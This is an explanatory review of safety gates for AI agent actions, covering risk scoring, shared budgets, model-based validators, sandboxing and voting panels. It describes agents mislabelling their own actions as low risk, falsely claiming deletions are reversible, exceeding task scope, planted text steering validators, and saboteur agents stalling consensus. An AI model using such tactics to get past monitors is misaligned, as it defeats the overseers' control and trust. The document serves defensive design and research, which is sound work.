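In He and Yu's design, whoever configures the control software has to choose its weights. This choice can affect the outcome more than the facts of the case do. If γ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the backup deletion would score 0.60, and under the example tiers no person would see it. The thresholds also have to suit the weights. With the original weights, irreversibility and uncertainty alone can raise a score no higher than 0.94, so the refusal threshold of 0.95 would never stop a deletion of narrow reach, even a disastrous one.

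Calibration means adjusting such numbers against cases with known outcomes. He and Yu set their thresholds using 100 scenarios (60 safe, 30 unsafe and 10 ambiguous) and kept another 400 for testing. Thirty unsafe cases across three technical fields are enough to check whether the thresholds are roughly right, but too few to represent rare disasters.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose continuing to calibrate cost estimates while the system is in use. Their system starts with a cautious estimate of each action's cost, tests it on past records, and later compares it with receipts that show how much money was lost or recovered. This suits purchases, which settle within days, better than deleted backups, which generate no such receipt until a disk fails.

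The inputs also need protection, above all from the agent that the gate is supposed to check. According to OpenHands' *Security*, its default analyser adds a required `security_risk` field to the tools that can change something. The model fills in this field when it writes the tool call, and the analyser returns that value, so the agent rates its own actions. This needs no second model call, but an attacker who persuades the model to delete files can also persuade it to label the deletion LOW. OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated and offers two analysers that match the call against fixed patterns, such as recursive delete commands. Taking the maximum of the ratings helps because a false LOW from the model cannot cancel a HIGH from a pattern, but it doesn't help when a mislabelled call matches no pattern.

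He and Yu's control software calculates the score itself, but the proposing agent compiles the supporting evidence, and short or stale evidence raises U. An agent could therefore lower its score by adding plenty of recent but irrelevant readings. This would have little effect on the backup deletion, where removing all uncertainty lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.90. A false description of the action would lower the score much more. If the gate accepted the agent's claim that the files were being archived and could be restored, the I term would fall to 0 and the score to 0.52, which is again low enough to avoid human review.

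Mohammadi and Bindschaedler prevent this by classifying each action from the tool's identity, its signed specification and the interface it calls, rather than from a label the agent supplies. When the system cannot identify an action, it assumes the highest-risk class that matches. This makes the people who write and audit the specifications the weak point.

### Low-risk actions that do harm together

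A gate that scores each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that extracts a whole set of records through many small, authorised queries. To detect this, a gate would need a record of which tables, files and endpoints the agent had already accessed. The validators in He and Yu's system shut down after each vote, so their only information about earlier actions comes from the proposal and the control software.

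The simplest remedy is a list of dangerous sequences. *AgentTrust* (2026) checks for seven, including data theft and password harvesting, and raises an alert when part of a sequence appears. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses more general rules about which tool calls may follow which. In one case, the rules permit two calls that are harmless separately, one that reads a database and one that updates a GitHub project, but block the update when database records would flow into it.

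Ravindran and Deochake tested how much these rules contributed by removing them from a hand-coded version of their policy. It still judged all 12 single-action scenarios correctly, but its score on the multi-step scenarios fell from eight out of eight to four, and it wrongly approved the other four. They had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the full version's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar sequences.

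A pilot of 24 runs on a live agent compared checks with and without memory of earlier events. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on one low-cost model and used simulated email, remote-login, GitHub and payment services. It faced four attacks and four closely related legitimate tasks, once each under three policies. With no check, all four attacks succeeded. With a check on each call in isolation, three succeeded, and the fourth failed only because the model gave up. The third policy checked the state that would result from each action, given everything that had happened before, and stopped all four attacks. The agent completed every legitimate task under all three policies. However, the pilot's designer chose both the attacks and the checks, and because the four attacks were fixed, the pilot did not test the third policy against an attacker who adapts.

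Another approach sets the threshold by the harm done over a whole task. *G-CARB* (Zijun Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026, a different group from He and Yu) uses the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a detail into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. If the task takes 50 actions and only the email does harm, the harm rate is 2 per cent per action, even if every such task ends in a leak.

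Their method replays recorded tasks and finds, for each possible threshold, how many tasks would have caused harm before the gate stopped the agent. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful tasks) / (1 + number of recorded tasks) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable share of harmful tasks. With 492 recorded tasks, as in their main experiment, and α at 5 per cent, the threshold may let through at most 23 harmful tasks.

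The experiment used two small models on AgentDojo. A gate tuned to the harm rate per action stayed within its limit, but at three of the four settings shown, harm occurred in as many tasks as with no gate (13.3 per cent at two settings and 22.5 per cent at the third). Gates tuned to whole tasks kept average harm below the chosen limit, although at strict limits they stopped almost every task. The per-action gate also used only the current action as input, which may explain some of the difference. The method's guarantee holds on average and only if future tasks resemble the recorded ones, which an attacker can prevent. It also covers only the kinds of harm the system is set up to count.

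### Cumulative budgets

Harm can also build up across many agents even when none of them does anything unusual. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler imagine 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. When a supplier announces a price rise, all the agents decide to buy at once. Every order is within its limit, but the total far exceeds what anyone approved.

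They address this with a shared budget. Before an action runs, the system estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery, using a cautious figure that the real loss should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. In the purchasing example, this is 52 per cent of the order's value. The system reserves that amount in the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the action if any of the three would go over budget. It confirms the reservation when the action goes through and releases it if someone cancels. A typical order of $15,000 would use $7,800, so the company's budget would cover 32 such orders.

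In 300 simulated runs, limits on individual orders let the fleet exceed the company's tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the individual limits let the whole sum through, while the budget let through $459,000. An automatic shutdown based on observed losses did worse than the budget because it reacted only after the money had gone. However, the budget let through only 14 per cent of the sudden burst of orders, some of which the company might have wanted.

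A budget can also limit how many times a single approved action is repeated. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes agents that issue an equivalent call when it is unclear whether the first one succeeded. An agent could then pay the same bill twice, even though each permission works only once. The paper proposes attaching the approval to the action itself, with a fixed number of executions.

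All of these budgets depend on accurate charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system guarantees only that the estimated charges stay within budget. Actual losses can still exceed the budget if the estimates are too low, or if one event causes many losses that the estimates treated as independent. The right charge can also depend on earlier actions. If a database has five restore points, deleting the first or second does little harm, but deleting the last one can mean losing the whole database. A fixed charge per deletion would be far too high for the first or far too low for the last, so the system has to recalculate the charge from the number of restore points that remain.

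## Language models as validators

The policy check approved the deletion of the last restore points because no rule covered them. An experienced administrator would have looked at what the directory held and refused, even without a rule. Some designs use a language model for this kind of review, since it can compare the agent's reason with the state of the system and object to something no rule anticipated. Models also make mistakes that a simple program would not, and designers disagree about how much weight to give a model's assessment.

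### What rules miss

He and Yu use fixed policies as the first check and add models for questions of context, such as whether other usable backups exist. They compared the two on 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, with five runs of each. Hand-written rules approved the unsafe changes in 34.7 per cent of runs. A single model that reviewed its own proposal approved them in 18.5 per cent, but it also rejected 8.7 per cent of the safe changes, compared with 2.1 per cent for the rules. The rules received only the structured request and its metadata, so a rule with access to the list of restore points might have caught some of the unsafe changes that the model caught.

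The text of a command can mislead a model too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program. What "clean" deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one workspace it removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A validator that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

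### One validator's work

The prompts for He and Yu's validators differ only in the block that assigns a role and in the description of the data the validator may read. The six roles cover security, Kubernetes operations, databases, access rights and compliance, cost and reliability, and backup and recovery.

For the backup deletion, the recovery validator would receive the proposal, the agent's evidence and reasons, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a read-only copy of the relevant system state. It has to judge whether the change is consistent with those conditions. Its answer is a small JSON object, which might contain the following (the values are invented):

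```
vote:        reject
confidence:  0.95
reason:      "/backups/active/ holds the only restore points
              for the production database"
```

If the output is malformed, the software repeats the required format and asks again, at most twice.

A specialised role tells a model which danger to look for. The recovery role, for example, directs it to check the backups, whereas a model asked only whether a change is safe must first choose among many possible dangers. In a preliminary test of He and Yu's whole gate, replacing the specialised roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals from 0.3 to 14.8 per cent and wrongful rejections from 3.1 to 15.1 per cent. But the specialised roles suited the test well, because its templates included the deletion of an only backup. They might help less with a danger that none of the six roles covers.

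### Calibrating confidence

The 0.95 confidence in the example means little until someone compares the validator's past votes with the right answers. A validator is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the votes it casts at 0.95 are correct. Suppose the recovery validator has cast 200 votes at that level and reviewers later found 150 of them correct. The gate should then treat a stated confidence of 0.95 as 0.75.

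In He and Yu's design, a validator's corrected confidence scales the weight of its approval, which can keep an overconfident validator from pushing an unsafe action over the threshold. A designated validator can also veto an action, but only if its corrected confidence is high enough. If the minimum for a veto were 0.8, correcting the recovery validator's confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 would cancel its veto, even though its objection was right.

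When He and Yu weighted all votes equally instead of by confidence, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent and wrongful rejections from 3.1 to 5.8 per cent. Their descriptions of how the final confidence score is produced are inconsistent. In one passage the control software computes it from the validator's record, and in another the validator returns and signs it, which could allow a validator to inflate its own score.

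Good records are also hard to collect. He and Yu's calibration set has only 30 unsafe cases, so a validator that judged 27 of them correctly could have a true accuracy of about 74 to 97 per cent. He and Yu recommend updating the scores from the outcomes of real decisions, because a provider can change a model at any time. But while operators can see what follows an approval, they rarely find out whether a rejected action would have done harm.

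### How much the validator should see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model validator in everyday use. Fixed rules allow some actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project. A model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks the rest against more than twenty default block rules, a list of exceptions and the user's requests.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and it keeps instructions planted in tool results away from the classifier. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things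 that users had plainly requested.

He and Yu's validators read the agent's reasons and evidence. For the backup deletion, a validator without tool results might object to an irreversible command that nobody had requested, but it could not discover that the directory held the only restore points. The control software can supply that fact, so the validator doesn't need the agent's account. He and Yu's control software does this with its copy of the system state.

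Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs a command in a container with no network access and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A model then validates the command by comparing a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the container to its earlier state.

In a test of 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks under Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 per cent under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper needs an environment that software can copy and restore, which is much easier for a programmer's workspace than for a production database.

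### How often models err

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reviews only the actions the first flags, and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the rate of wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But because it can only unblock actions, it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a set of 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

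Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher error rates in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents cancelled jobs, restarted services and deleted old files and code branches, and some of their actions went beyond what the task allowed. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a verifier on finished customer-service tasks, so its figures describe whole tasks rather than single actions.

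| Model check | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tested by Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, tested by Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, same test | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, same test | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |
| Retail verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | 39% of 137 | 17% of 92 |

The two results for Claude Code differ partly because the tests defined a dangerous action differently. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

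Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the same checkers judge the same actions again. Wrongful approvals fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and wrongful rejections from 10–42 per cent to 2–3 per cent. Stronger models did not reliably help. For Codex and Qwen Code, they approved slightly more of the forbidden actions. For Claude Code, wrongful approvals fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Validators therefore need the organisation's limits in writing, however capable the model is.

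Human reviewers can miss more dangerous actions than a model does. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

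### What happens after a rejection

A correct rejection stops the harm but leaves the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on whole tasks in 2,970 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without a check. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked it before execution. The third added the company's rules to the checker's prompt.

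On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the checks intercepted 94.1 per cent of the rule-breaking calls. But with the rules in the checker's prompt, the agent completed only 21.5 per cent of tasks, and 0.6 per cent without breaking a rule. Across all settings, the agents completed at most 5.3 per cent of tasks safely. Planning and checking together multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

Sah and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success largely to agents that could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection. But in their data, rejections seem to have made only a small difference to overall completion. Agents completed 18.7 per cent of the tasks in which the checker rejected something and no other error occurred, and only 21.3 per cent of those with no rejection or error.

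The checkers also had trouble with invented data. In one unchecked conversation, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A model that reads the conversation can easily overlook invented details like these. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results.

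Their set-up let the agent's last proposal run after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 conversations, so it barely affected the results, but the same rule would defeat the purpose of a safety gate. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

### The power to overrule

The harm a mistaken reviewer can do also depends on its authority. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) asked an agent to choose, from seven policy options, the one that served everyone best without breaking a limit that protected one party. A second model reviewed the choice and recommended an option. Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the recommended option always replaced the agent's choice. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer showed that the agent's choice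 broke the limit and the recommended option did not, and a program confirmed the figures.

When the agent's choice was already correct, broad override made it wrong in 85 of 96 cases with each of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The evidence gate made none of them wrong, as its design guarantees, and it changed as many violations to the best option as broad override did. But it could not improve a choice that was permitted but second-best. In a separate set of tasks about funding public projects, this limitation lowered the share of such choices that ended at the best option by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral.

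Ali also gave the reviewers explicit options to keep the choice, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated, so a gate should not rely on an uncertain validator to escalate.

A validator in an n-of-m gate cannot substitute its own action, so it can harm a good proposal only by blocking it. The gate could require evidence for a veto. For example, the recovery validator would name the directory and the missing restore points, and a program would confirm them against the backup records. But requiring such proof for every objection would be dangerous, because a safety gate sometimes has to stop an action over a danger that no program can yet confirm. Ali's gate, by contrast, keeps the agent's choice when the reviewer's evidence fails.

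### Should a model have a vote?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signed but Not Safe* that the decisive check should be deterministic code. They compared code with a model checker on the same decisions. Their agents received a request with two mandatory requirements and had to choose values for three settings. A model turned the request into a list of requirements, each with a condition that code could evaluate, and both checkers compared the agents' decision with that list.

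Under attack, Qwen3-8B made 61 decisions that broke a requirement. The code checker flagged 48 of them (78.7 per cent) and the language model checker flagged 36 (59.0 per cent). The code checker also raised fewer false alarms. Two other models made only 4 and 11 such decisions, too few to show a clear difference between the checkers. Chen and colleagues did not test flagship models or a stronger prompt for the language model checker.

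In a separate arrangement where the model checker made the final decision, unsafe decisions under attack were 20.1 percentage points more common than with code and a digitally signed list. Most of that gap came from attacks that altered the list as it passed between agents, which the signature detected. In one of the other two kinds of attack, the unsafe rate was 16.7 per cent with the model and 14.6 per cent with the code. In the other, it was 18.8 per cent with the model and 12.5 per cent with the code.

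The code's remaining errors came from the list, which a model had written. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no unsafe decision got through. When an attacker added one line to the request before the model wrote the list, the rate of unsafe decisions rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with Gemma-4-12b. Even when only code makes the decision, then, a system can depend on a model's judgement at an earlier step.

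Rules written by people avoid that dependence. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used four short programs to check an airline agent's calls before they reached its database. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from one rule about cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four was right only 5 per cent of the times it blocked one. The *ToolGuardian* paper likewise warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". It allows models to help interpret a policy, as long as the policy stays explicit and testable.

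Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current data. For those rules, the evidence favours code. Some of the sentences that Yang and colleagues added to the requests are already policy rules, such as one that allowed the deletion of only a named user's files in a named project. The models still made mistakes, whereas a policy engine that can look up a file's owner and project could apply these rules exactly. For decisions that such rules can't cover, a gate without models cannot catch the danger. No general rule can settle whether a command may delete certain files when one user has asked for exactly that and another would be horrified.

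The order of the checks determines how much harm a model's mistakes can do. If an action must pass the policy check before any model votes on it, the models can only reject actions that the policy permits, so adding them will block some safe actions but cannot let more unsafe ones through. If the policy check is instead one of three equal votes under a 2-of-3 rule, two mistaken models can approve an action that the policy forbids.

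## Isolating the validators

Several validators are safer than one only if whatever misleads one does not also reach the others. Isolation keeps each validator away from anything that could distort its vote and anything it could damage. It takes four forms, each with a drawback.

| What the validator is separated from | Failure this prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context and memory | The validator adopts the agent's mistake | It may lack facts that the agent found |
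| The other validators' votes | One wrong verdict spreads through the panel | A validator that spots a danger cannot alert the others |
| The systems acted on | A faulty validator changes or leaks what it inspects | It cannot look up a missing fact |
| Untrusted text in the proposal | Planted instructions steer the vote | The text may contain evidence |

A sealed container with no network access separates a validator from the live systems and from the other validators. The container does not restrict what the control software puts in it, which may include the agent's reasoning or an attacker's text.

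### The agent's context and memory

In the backup example, the agent would explain that "active" means backups still in progress. A validator that accepted this explanation would find the deletion sensible. Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem because it receives neither the agent's explanations nor its tool results. Anthropic also removes the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls.

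Isolation can also withhold information the classifier needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

The classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls because some actions are hard to judge without them. For example, an agent might write a script to a file and run it two steps later. The command that runs the script shows almost nothing about what the script does, but the classifier can check its contents in the call that wrote the file. The record of the agent's actions is useful evidence, but the agent's explanation of them can mislead the classifier.

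Delegation complicates this separation. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A validator that monitors only the second agent would then treat the task as authorised, even if no user had asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the task is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's words. The classifier runs again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read had hijacked it, but if this second check flags a problem, it only adds a warning to the result.

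Some agents save notes for later sessions, so a mistake or an instruction planted by an attacker can influence future work. A validator avoids this if it starts afresh for every vote and never loads the notes. He and Yu's validators start afresh, but they receive the agent's evidence and stated reasons, so a misleading explanation can still reach them.

### The validator sandbox

He and Yu's prototype takes each validator through five steps:

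1. The control software fetches the part of the system's state that this validator may read, such as the list of restore points, and saves it as a JSON file.
2. It starts a container with a read-only file system and makes the JSON file available inside. A program called gVisor intercepts the container's requests to the operating system, which gives hostile code fewer ways to attack the host machine.
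3. The container has no network connection, so the validator cannot query the live database or contact an outside server.
4. The validator reaches its language model through a local proxy. Before the proxy forwards a request to an outside provider, it strips out credentials and redacts API keys, internal network addresses and random-looking strings.
5. The validator writes its signed vote to temporary memory. The control software collects the vote and destroys the container, along with the state file and everything else in it.

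The validator never holds credentials that would let it change the system, so an attacker who takes control of it gains a vote but cannot delete anything directly. The validator also has no network access, so it has no direct way to send the state file elsewhere. Its container is discarded after each vote, so a planted instruction cannot remain there to affect the next one. He and Yu keep containers ready in advance, and starting one adds less than 150 milliseconds.

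The main drawback is that the validator depends on what the control software fetches. If the state file omits the list of restore points, for example, the recovery validator should reject the deletion or ask for more information. He and Yu wrote 40 scenarios with too little data for a definite answer but left them out of their main safety figures, which therefore do not show whether the validators are cautious enough when the state file is incomplete.

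The proxy can also redact evidence a validator needs. A random-looking string might be a password, but it might also be the identifier that links a snapshot to its database. Conversely, the filter can miss confidential information written in ordinary words. He and Yu acknowledge that calls to outside models may expose operational details, and they suggest local models for organisations that cannot accept this. Their experiments measured how validators voted on safe and unsafe changes, but did not include attempts to break out of the container or smuggle data through the proxy.

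### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, April 2026) puts the sandbox around the proposing agent by splitting the system into two processes. One runs the agent's language model and cannot read files, run commands or use tools. It can contact only its model provider and the other process, called the engine, which checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. An attacker who fully controls the agent can still only make proposals.

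The open-source version also tests its isolation each time the agent process starts, to catch a misconfigured sandbox before the agent does any work. The process tries to write a file, read a known file on the host and open a forbidden network connection. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

The engine has four stages of checking:

| Stage | What decides | Attacks blocked | Median time |
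|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Lists of permitted and forbidden actions and paths | 43 | under 1 ms |
| Classifier | 37 text patterns and a small model that detects injected instructions | 163 | 1.9 s |
| Language model | A different model from the agent's | 73 | 2.1 s |
| Person | The user | 1 | not reported |

Rules decide the clear cases and pass the rest to the classifier stage, where either the patterns or the small model can block an action. If the small model flags a possible attack with less than 85 per cent confidence, the language model decides. If that model's result is also uncertain, the engine asks the user and treats no reply within five minutes as a refusal. An error at any stage also blocks the action.

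The checks run in sequence, and a rule that permits an action ends the process, so one overly broad rule can let a harmful action through before any other check examines it. In an n-of-m gate, the same faulty rule would supply only one approval.

Fokou tested the engine by sending it harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. In earlier trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had refused every attack, so those trials could not show how well the engine worked. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9 per cent) and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36 per cent). The counts in the table add up to 280, so they appear to come from the strictest settings.

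The small model caused 14 of those 18 wrongful rejections. It was trained to recognise injected instructions in text, and it misread ordinary file contents and emails as attacks. Seven kinds of action, including file deletion and email, therefore skip it by default and go straight to the language model.

That language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives only the action's type and contents, not the conversation, the user's task or the agent's history. Fokou attributes the three missed attacks to this lack of context. The attacks were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists a program's settings. Each could be harmless or harmful depending on the task.

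The results would probably be worse on a new set of attacks, because the tests exposed gaps in Fokou's first policy and the reported figures come from after Fokou added rules and 17 text patterns to close them. The engine wrongly rejected none of 50 legitimate actions, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. By default, the engine makes at most 100 language-model checks a day, to stop an attacker from triggering unlimited calls. Fokou argues that the first two stages are safe without the language model, although the model settled 73 of the 280 attacks.

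As a further safeguard, Parallax copies a file before deleting it. This could preserve the restore points, but the copies would take up as much space as the deletion freed.

### Blind votes and discussion

In a blind vote, each validator decides without knowing how the others have voted. The validators in He and Yu's work vote this way, in parallel containers that cannot communicate. The alternative is to let validators read one another's verdicts and reasons before they decide.

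Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured how a shared opinion affects a panel. Six open models judged whether texts were safe, first alone and then after a message that showed six supposed colleagues either abstaining or giving the wrong answer. The panel flagged a text if at least four models called it unsafe, which corresponds to a 3-of-6 rule for approval.

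| What the models saw before voting | Harmless items flagged by the average model | Harmless items flagged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six colleagues who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six colleagues who say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

When the models voted alone, the majority corrected many individual mistakes. After the false message, most models were wrong on every harmless item, so the majority was wrong too. The share of harmful items that the panel missed hardly changed, at 6.3 per cent without a message and 7.7 per cent with a misleading one. The models were much more likely to accept a warning than a reassurance. In a gate, such messages would mainly cause the panel to block safe actions.

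Some models changed correct verdicts when a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe. Qwen2.5-7B changed 99.4 per cent of these verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B changed 75.8 per cent. Two other models changed about a third, and the remaining two changed none. This matters even in a blind vote, because an agent could resubmit a rejected action with a comment that the security validator has already approved it. The control software should remove such claims from the proposal.

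Hu and Qu wrote the colleagues' messages themselves, and the models judged text rather than tool calls. They also tested four OpenAI models, none of them a flagship, and the results were mixed. GPT-4.1 mini changed 8 to 20 per cent of its correct verdicts on harmless items, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4 mini changed 12 to 58 per cent.

Exchanging arguments might work better than a list of verdicts. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with small models that judged whether a student's answer was correct. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

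Every debate was less accurate than its strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. The losses were largest when the judges were different models. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident but mistaken critic can persuade a correct judge to change its answer. However, they did not compare the debates with a blind vote among the same three judges. In a separate test, the best blind panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against debate than for voting.

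Discussion can also fail to end. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number that one of them had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Even without a saboteur, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, merely mentioning in the instructions that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

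Berdoz and colleagues then added Byzantine agents, told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, to a group of eight honest ones. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make the group's success rate collapse. Most of the failed runs ran out of time, and the group seldom agreed on a wrong number. If a gate waited for its validators to agree and failed closed, an attacker who controlled one of them could block nearly every action. In a blind 2-of-3 vote, the same attacker would have one vote, and the other two validators could still approve a safe action.

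The experiment used two small models from one family and one style of sabotage. It also required every honest agent to hold the same number, whereas a gate needs only n of its m validators to approve.

There is still a good case for letting validators discuss an action. In a blind 2-of-3 vote on the backup deletion, the other two validators can outvote the recovery validator. If it could show them the list of restore points, they might reject the deletion too. Laddha and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate improved the scoring of open-ended answers. Deciding whether an action makes sense in context may be more like scoring an open-ended answer than checking one against a known solution.

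A gate could give validators new facts without revealing each other's votes. After a blind first round, the control software would take the fact behind any rejection, confirm it against the backup records and add it to the state file. A new set of validators would then vote blind on the fuller information, though the extra round would take longer. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after the validators see shared material, but they did not test this.

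*Structural Patterns*, a guide to delegating work to AI agents, also recommends that validators vote blind and that dissenters explain their votes. It proposes rejecting an action if the validators' reasons are more than 95 per cent alike, because this may indicate collusion. Validators that run on the same model may give nearly identical reasons without colluding, so the test could block many safe actions.

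### Text inside the proposal

A container cannot protect a validator from text that the control software gives it. The proposal may include a log entry, file name or email that an attacker wrote. An ordinary program can receive instructions and data through separate inputs, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that markers between the parts do not solve this, because the model still processes them together. Text supplied as evidence can therefore act as an instruction and affect the vote.

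He and Yu use three defences. They put the proposal into typed fields, mark the boundary between instructions and data, and use different models so that text which misleads one is less likely to mislead all. They write that typed fields keep data from being read as instructions, but a field that accepts a string, such as the stated reason or the path, can hold a whole sentence. They acknowledge elsewhere that the risk remains. They report no experiments that test these defences against planted text.

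Stricter types offer more protection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) divides the work between a model that reads untrusted content and another that chooses actions. The first may send the second only values of restricted types, such as whole numbers or true-or-false answers, and never free text. Applied to the backup deletion, this could leave a validator with three fields:

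```
deletes_files:              true
restore_points_remaining:   0
user_named_this_directory:  false
```

None of these values can carry an instruction. They can still be wrong, because planted text might mislead the first model into reporting three remaining restore points. Where possible, an ordinary program should supply the values from trusted records. But once a danger is expressed as a number in a field, a policy rule can catch it without a language model. Strict types therefore work best for dangers that someone has already anticipated, where a model's judgement is least needed.

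Another approach is to withhold the text and refer to it by a label. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a pattern in which the model that can use tools never reads untrusted data. It can, for example, ask a second model to find an email address and pass the result to a tool as a named variable without seeing the address. A validator could judge an action the same way, but it could not tell whether the address belonged to a colleague or a stranger unless trusted software supplied that fact.

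Google built a related check into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that examines each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it if it does not serve the user's goal. This model receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. Parker concedes that the second model has less context, but argues that its task is simpler because it only has to approve or reject. The article gives no figures for how often the model is right.

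Sometimes the text cannot be withheld from a validator because it is the action being judged. A validator that must decide whether an email reveals a secret has to read the email, and Parallax's language model has to read the command it judges. Parallax instructs that model to repeat a secret string in its answer and blocks the action if the string is missing. This check can catch planted text that disrupts the whole answer, but not planted text that changes only the verdict.

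A gate can limit the damage by controlling which validators read free text. If two of five validators read it and the other three receive only trusted, typed facts, a 3-of-5 rule requires approval from at least one validator that does not read the text. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the two that read the text could approve the action by themselves.

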